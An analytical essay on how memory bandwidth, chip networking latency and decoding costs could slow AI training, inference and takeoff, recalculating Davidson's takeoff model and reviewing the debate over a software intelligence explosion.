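Reinforcement learning brings the same limits into training, because the model has to decode its own attempts at tasks. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If developers train on everything the model writes, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic, but it can take up much more of the time. For example, if training runs at 35% utilisation and generation at 5%, generation occupies the chips for 70% of the time and overall utilisation is 14%. Developers who discard many of the attempts would spend an even larger share of the time on generation.

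Dean assumes utilisation of 35% in pretraining and 20% in post-training, the later stage that is largely reinforcement learning. He expects post-training to grow from 40% of training compute in 2024 to 60% in 2026 and 95% by late 2027. These figures imply that average utilisation falls from 29% in 2024 to 21% by late 2027, even if the chips stay the same. A takeoff model that converts training spending into FLOP at a constant rate would leave out this decline of more than a quarter.

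Long attempts also take time that developers cannot easily reduce by spending more money. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes, so a three-month run can fit about 3,900 of them in sequence. Developers can run thousands in parallel and start new attempts before the slowest ones finish, but the late attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

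### Getting more tokens from the same memory

Some of the ways AI developers reduce the bytes each worker needs make a FLOP-based count of workers more accurate, but sparse (mixture-of-experts) models can make it less accurate. A sparse model saves both arithmetic and memory reads when it serves one request, but it saves fewer reads when it serves many at once, because different requests need different experts. By Erdil's formula, if each token uses one expert in 16, a step with 16 requests reads 64% of the expert weights and a step with 64 requests reads 98%. Each request still needs only a sixteenth of a dense model's arithmetic, so it takes roughly 16 times as many requests to keep the arithmetic units busy. Dividing the experts among many chips adds little traffic, though, which is how DeepSeek-V3 can combine high speed with moderate cost.

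Smaller caches help most with long contexts. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token in its cache. Erdil calculates that reading this cache at a context of 100,000 tokens costs $6.06 per million tokens generated. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which makes this cost about six times lower. The compression adds enough arithmetic that compute, rather than memory bandwidth, can become the limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. For such a model, an estimate based on FLOP could be close to accurate, as long as it includes the extra operations.

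Speculative decoding lets the large model produce several tokens each time it reads its weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step and keeps those before the first one it rejects. A correction rule gives the output the same statistical distribution as the large model's own. If the large model accepts each drafted token with 80% probability, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens per step on average. In Erdil's calculations for 16-bit models, drafting with an 8-billion-parameter model raises the best-value speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the cost per million tokens only from $6.54 to $7.33.

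Providers can also process prompts and generate answers on separate chips. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) includes this method in its benchmark of AI chips, and Nvidia has announced the Rubin CPX, a chip specialised for inference. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents will need more of this specialisation because their ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic varies widely between uses. According to *How fast can an LLM go?*, separating the two jobs mostly saves money at present, because the same chips are still the best at both. Separation doesn't reduce the bytes that a worker reads for each token.

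Keeping the weights in memory on the processor itself raises bandwidth far more than any of these methods. The Cerebras WSE-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, can read 21,000 terabytes per second from its own memory. By Dean's estimates of chip costs, per dollar it offers roughly 100 times the bandwidth of an H100 but less than a hundredth of the memory. The 70-billion-parameter model would need two of these processors to hold its weights, and the remaining memory would fit only one 100,000-token cache, so such hardware suits a few fast workers with short contexts.

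Newer chips, larger servers and better software have recently increased the number of agents served per megawatt by more than FLOP/s would suggest. Artificial Analysis replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while meeting targets for speed and response time. Forkast reports that at 20 tokens per second, Nvidia's GB300 rack supports 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 20 times as many as the H200. Each chip in that rack has only about 1.7 times the H200's memory bandwidth and 2.3 times its 16-bit FLOP/s. Nvidia says it measured up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agent tasks with its next system, Vera Rubin.

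Part of the improvement needs no new hardware. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how the company used its AI system Maxwell to rewrite the software that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200 chips. Peak output was three times that of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, and with more than a hundred simultaneous sessions, each user received tokens twice as fast. The chips' FLOP/s and bandwidth had not changed, so a count based on both limits needs a utilisation figure for each, and both figures can rise over time.

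## How takeoff speed changes when bandwidth or networking lags

Davidson's six-OOM example can illustrate how a bandwidth or networking bottleneck affects takeoff. In the example, the effective compute of the largest training run grows at 110% a year (30 points from spending, 40 from FLOP per dollar and 40 from software), reaching a million-fold increase in 12.6 years. The recalculations below are illustrations, not output from Davidson's simulation. They assume constant growth rates and leave out the speedup from AI that does research.

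### Slower hardware progress

Suppose hardware becomes more useful only as fast as its memory bandwidth grows. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 4.1 years. Scaling hardware's 40% by that ratio gives:

40% × 2.3 ÷ 4.1 ≈ 22%

Effective compute then grows at 92% a year, and crossing the gap takes 15 years, 2.4 years longer than before. The three-to-five-year range for the bandwidth doubling time gives crossing times of 13.7 to 15.6 years. If hardware improved only as fast as PCI Express links, which doubled in speed every six years, crossing the gap would take 16.2 years.

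The delay is modest because hardware supplies little more than a third of the growth. Even if useful hardware progress stopped, spending and software alone would cross the gap in 19.7 years.

Fifteen years is probably too long for training. If peak FLOP per dollar kept growing at 40% a year, utilisation would have to fall 14-fold, for example from 40% to 3%. Long before that, chip designers would find it profitable to add bandwidth instead of arithmetic. Bandwidth and arithmetic throughput improved at nearly the same rate from the H100 to the B200, and if that trend continued, the crossing time would hardly change.

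### A ceiling on training runs

Networking could also stop training runs from growing at all, as the latency wall would. In the original example, the physical compute of the largest run grows by 3.8 OOMs and software supplies the other 2.2. If physical compute can grow by only 3 OOMs, it reaches that ceiling after 9.9 years, when effective compute has grown by 4.7 OOMs. Software alone then takes another 7.4 years to supply the remaining 1.3 OOMs, so crossing the gap takes about 17 years.

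Software takes 5.8 years to improve tenfold, so every OOM that the ceiling removes adds 5.8 years:

| Growth in physical compute before the ceiling | Year the run reaches it | Time to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 OOMs or more | not before the end | 12.6 years |
| 3 OOMs | 9.9 | 17.3 years |
| 2 OOMs | 6.6 | 23.0 years |
| 1 OOM | 3.3 | 28.8 years |

A ceiling reduces growth more than slow hardware progress does because it also makes extra spending useless. Growth drops from 110% to 40% a year, compared with 92% in the first illustration.

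A ceiling at three OOMs is plausible. The example starts with a run of 10³⁰ effective FLOP. If algorithms had improved 100-fold between 2020 and that run, it would take 10²⁸ physical FLOP. The latency wall, at 2 × 10³¹ physical FLOP, would be 3.3 OOMs higher, and crossing that gap would take 15.5 years.

Developers might partly compensate for the ceiling by letting AI think for longer. GATE assumes that a 100-fold increase in runtime compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, about 370 times as much runtime compute per task would make up for the missing 1.3 OOMs. But long reasoning relies on decoding, so developers would exchange a network bottleneck for a memory bandwidth bottleneck.

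### A ceiling that lifts

Companies might keep buying chips after their largest training runs stop growing, since the chips can earn money by running AI. Suppose the stock of chips keeps growing as before, and in year 15 a new technique lets a single run use all of them. The largest run becomes 36 times bigger. Effective compute goes from 0.4 OOMs below what AGI requires just before the change to 1.2 OOMs above it once a developer completes the new run.

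If the ceiling lifts before year 12.6, training returns to its original path and takeoff lasts no longer than it would have without the ceiling. If it lifts between years 12.6 and 17.3, takeoff ends as soon as someone can train on the accumulated chips.

The year-15 case takes more years from start to finish than the original example. But for the five years before the change, effective compute grows by only 0.17 OOMs a year instead of 0.48, and then it grows by 1.6 OOMs almost at once. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives several reasons why speed matters, including the time available to respond to clear evidence of danger and to do safety research on systems similar to the dangerous ones. A jump at the end removes much of that time, even when the whole takeoff lasts longer.

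The jump could be sudden or gradual, depending on what lifts the ceiling. An algorithm that made larger batches useful would work on existing chips. Better links usually come with new chips, so they would help only as companies replaced their stock. If the stock doubled every year, as physical compute does in the example, half of it would be less than a year old, so the change would still be fairly quick.

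Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better interconnects can increase the size of training runs by at most two orders of magnitude with anything like current technology. Any further growth would have to come from bigger batches or wider, shallower models, which could work on existing chips.

In Davidson's model, the fastest takeoffs already come from a jump in the share of the world's chips that one run uses, and poor networking would keep that share low before the jump. Suppose that in his toy model, with a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a networking advance at the start of takeoff let the largest run grow 100-fold at once. Takeoff would then last five years instead of eight, because only 2 OOMs would remain to be covered at 0.4 OOMs a year.

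### Before, during or after training

A constraint that acts before AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks delays takeoff without lengthening it. If physical compute stops growing for five years before that milestone and then resumes its old growth rate, with no stock of unused chips and with software still improving, the milestone and AGI both arrive 3.2 years late. The time between them is still 12.6 years. A one-off halving of utilisation delays progress by about seven and a half months, and it lengthens takeoff only if it happens after the 20% milestone.

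On Davidson's central estimates, the constraints on training would probably begin to matter around the start of takeoff. He puts the 20% milestone at 10³² effective FLOP and AGI at 10³⁶. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, each FLOP in 2028 will be worth about 6,600 FLOP from 2020, so reaching the 20% milestone that year would take 1.5 × 10²⁸ physical FLOP. Training runs on eight-chip H100 servers start to lose efficiency near that size. AGI in 2031 would take 5.6 × 10³⁰ physical FLOP, which is well above the size that even 72-chip racks can train efficiently, though still below the latency wall.

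AGI might need much less compute than that. If it took only 10³² effective FLOP, developers could train it in 2028, before any of these limits had much effect. A hardware delay might therefore lengthen takeoff only if AGI takes more compute to train.

Constraints on running AI take effect after training. Davidson measures takeoff mainly by whether AI can replace workers. In his illustration, an AI can perform half of all cognitive tasks, but there is only enough runtime compute for one copy, so it cannot replace the workers who do them.

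Slow memory is likely to delay the second milestone more than the first, which would lengthen takeoff by this measure. Davidson assumes that AGI needs 100 times as much runtime compute per worker as AI for the easiest tasks, and the hardest jobs probably also involve longer contexts. At a context of 100,000 tokens, a FLOP count can overstate the number of AI workers that chips can run 26-fold. Suppose the overstatement is twofold at the 20% milestone and 26-fold at the second, and that by the FLOP count there are just enough chips at each. With runtime compute also growing at 110% a year, the first milestone comes 0.6 years late and the second 3.0 years late, so takeoff is 2.3 years longer.

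Most of Davidson's simulations have far more runtime compute than they need. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* says there is typically enough to run 10 billion AGIs less than two years after the first is trained. In these simulations, a 26-fold error in runtime compute would delay full automation little or not at all. The error would matter most if AGI is easy to train, because the limits on use, rather than those on training, may then slow takeoff.

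A shortage of AI workers would show up more clearly in measures of economic impact. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output depends on how many AI workers the economy can run, so slow decoding could make takeoff slow by this definition even if the best AI was still improving quickly.

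### Improving several technologies together

Besides designing faster arithmetic units, automated AI researchers could work on the bottleneck itself by designing better memory, packaging and network equipment. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish feedback loops in AI software, chip technology and chip production. The last two loops could remove a shortage of bandwidth, but only if the technologies a chip depends on improve together.

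Economists use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how well one input can make up for a lack of another. Jones and Tonetti use it to model output as a combination of complementary tasks. For a chip with two equally important inputs, both starting at 1, it is:

speed = (½ × arithmetic^ρ + ½ × data movement^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so more of one can largely replace the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and improving only one eventually stops helping. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of the inputs' product, a case called Cobb–Douglas.

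| Elasticity σ | ρ | Speed if only arithmetic improves 100-fold | Speed if both improve 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 100 |

The last two rows describe real chips running a fixed program. If a chip spends half its time calculating and half moving data, and cannot do both at once, ρ is −1. If the two activities overlap completely, the slower one determines the total running time. This is the roofline rule, shown in the bottom row.

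Over several years, engineers have more ways to substitute compute for bandwidth. They can recalculate results instead of storing them, compress the cache or change the shape of the model. The elasticity of substitution is therefore higher for the whole industry than for a single program, but nobody has measured it.

Bandwidth and latency between chips look like strong complements in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation. Improving latency alone makes the largest efficient dense training run on H100s 5 times bigger, and improving bandwidth alone makes it 20 times bigger, but improving both makes it 2,500 times bigger. The gains from AI that sped up work on only one of them would therefore be a poor guide to what hardware research could achieve.

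Complementary technologies can slow hardware progress when research improves some of them more slowly than others, and the evidence suggests that it does. From 2006 to 2022, cumulative semiconductor research grew by 5.4% a year. Based on Epoch AI's hardware trends, each doubling of that research coincided with about 5.6 doublings of arithmetic speed but only 3.1 doublings of memory bandwidth. This assumes that memory research grew as fast as the total. If a boom raised research growth to 10% a year and the same ratios held, arithmetic speed would grow by 56% a year and bandwidth by 31%. The gap between these growth rates would nearly double, from 13 to 25 percentage points.

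Companies would presumably respond by moving researchers to memory, and AI researchers may be easier to reassign than people. But new memory and packaging also need test equipment and factories. Davidson limits how much AGIs could speed up hardware research as a whole without extra equipment to about 100-fold. The limit could be much lower for a memory technology that depends more on physical trials than chip design does.

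### Whether software can continue alone

The 17-year result assumes that software keeps improving at 40% a year after training runs stop growing. If AI researchers had quadrupled that pace by then, the last 1.3 OOMs would take less than two years instead of 7.4. If the pace instead halved because software progress depends on more compute, those OOMs would take nearly 15 years.

Researchers disagree about which is more likely. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI algorithms, and the better algorithms make AI researchers more numerous or more capable, without any new hardware. It requires high returns to research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation much like GATE's for hardware research:

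growth rate of software = θ × software^(−β) × (research effort)^λ

Here β measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves, and the return on research, r, is λ ÷ β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort, and progress accelerates indefinitely when r is above 1.

Epoch AI's best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Its estimate of r for Stockfish was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software were all above 1, but Epoch AI could not rule out values below 1 for any of them. It also noted that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, which might mean that software progress depends on better hardware.

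That dependence is the main point of dispute. AI researchers need compute to run experiments, so adding researchers may not help if the number of experiments stays the same. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate that the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI argues that if AI research were similar, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. AI could help produce more chips, but companies would first have to use it throughout the semiconductor supply chain.

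Davidson's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), gives compute and cognitive labour equal weight in the same constant-elasticity formula and holds compute fixed. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, at which unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only sixfold. Davidson thinks a limit below tenfold is implausible, because so many brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. His best guess for ρ is between −0.2, where the limit is about 32-fold, and 0, where there is no limit.

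He also doubts that elasticity estimates from manufacturing apply. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, industries find new production methods that suit the inputs they have, which raises the elasticity, and AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

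Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can rise even when total compute does not. This may not help if only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, since those would still need nearly as much compute as the largest run. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer of these large experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence that algorithmic progress does not depend only on near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if compute were fixed, because the total supply grew rapidly throughout that period.

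Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity is 2.58, which makes the two inputs look like strong substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages as models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

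The two results have opposite implications. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough. Below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They have only 27 observations and assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so the second estimate is especially weak.

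*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by Josephson's team, provides some support for the frontier version. It found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and test.

A high elasticity is not enough for an explosion if compute accounts for most of the research input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on compute. In the Cobb–Douglas case, where ρ = 0, only the remaining third of the return comes from labour, which divides the paper's estimates of r by three and puts them all below 1. Davidson considers ρ = 0 comfortably high enough for an explosion, so the disagreement is about compute's share as well as the elasticity.

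Ho and Whitfill think the existing data cannot settle the question. They propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. They would also test how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones, though doing so at the frontier would take a frontier-sized budget.

In his April 2025 note, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. In August, Davidson and Tom Houlden considered a smaller acceleration in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same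 period.

The AI Futures Project's model includes experiment compute as a limit on research. In some of its simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades until companies get more compute. The outcome depends largely on how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, because this skill lets researchers learn more from each experiment. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines, along with better evidence and modelling.

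The model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research and chip production. Partly for that reason, Eli Lifland, one of its developers, gives a 60% probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding, compared with the model's 43%. That increase would be too large if memory, packaging and networks all had to improve before new chips became much more useful.

### Data movement in the software dispute

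None of the formulas in this dispute separates arithmetic from data movement. Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute from each chip's FLOP/s and hourly rent. A constant utilisation rate would not affect their estimate of the elasticity. But if utilisation fell over the decade, the price of useful compute fell more slowly than they assume, and the true elasticity in their raw-compute version would be higher than 2.58.

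Leaving bandwidth and networking out of a takeoff model could matter more for AI systems that do research than for the experiments they run. These systems work by decoding, often with long contexts, which relies heavily on memory bandwidth. Many experiments are small training runs, which keep arithmetic units busy and don't need huge networks. Lagging bandwidth would therefore mostly reduce the supply of research labour, unless the experiments involved a lot of reinforcement learning.

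How much this slows research depends on the elasticity. As an illustration, suppose a FLOP count implies that AI has increased research labour 10,000-fold, but the true figure is 26 times lower, about 385-fold. With compute for experiments fixed and the two inputs equally weighted, the initial pace of software progress is:

| Elasticity σ | ρ | Pace with 10,000 times the labour | Pace with 385 times the labour |
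|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 3,200 | 130 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

If labour and compute are substitutes, the 26-fold error in the number of workers causes a 25-fold error in the pace of research. With an elasticity of substitution close to the manufacturing estimate, the same error changes the pace by only about 15%, because a shortage of experiments is already limiting research. People who expect a rapid software explosion therefore have the most reason to model memory bandwidth.

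METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines labour and compute with a Cobb–Douglas formula but allows no substitution between research tasks. Once AI does its tasks much faster than people could, the number of AI workers makes no difference, because only the remaining human tasks limit the labour input. Automating a fraction f of the tasks multiplies the labour input by 1 ÷ (1 − f), or tenfold at 90% automation. In this model, slow decoding would matter only if it made AI too slow at the tasks it had taken over.

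Limits on networking could even help software research if frontier-sized experiments are the bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the number of these experiments is proportional to research compute divided by the compute of the largest training run. If latency stopped the largest run from growing while research compute grew at 70% a year, a company could run 70% more frontier-sized experiments each year. The limit would delay AGI directly, but it would also let researchers test more ideas at full scale.

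These experiments would still take as long as the largest training runs, often several months, and some would have to wait for the results of others. More chips would let a company run more experiments at once, but would not speed up those that must run in sequence. According to a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. Latency is one physical source of such limits.
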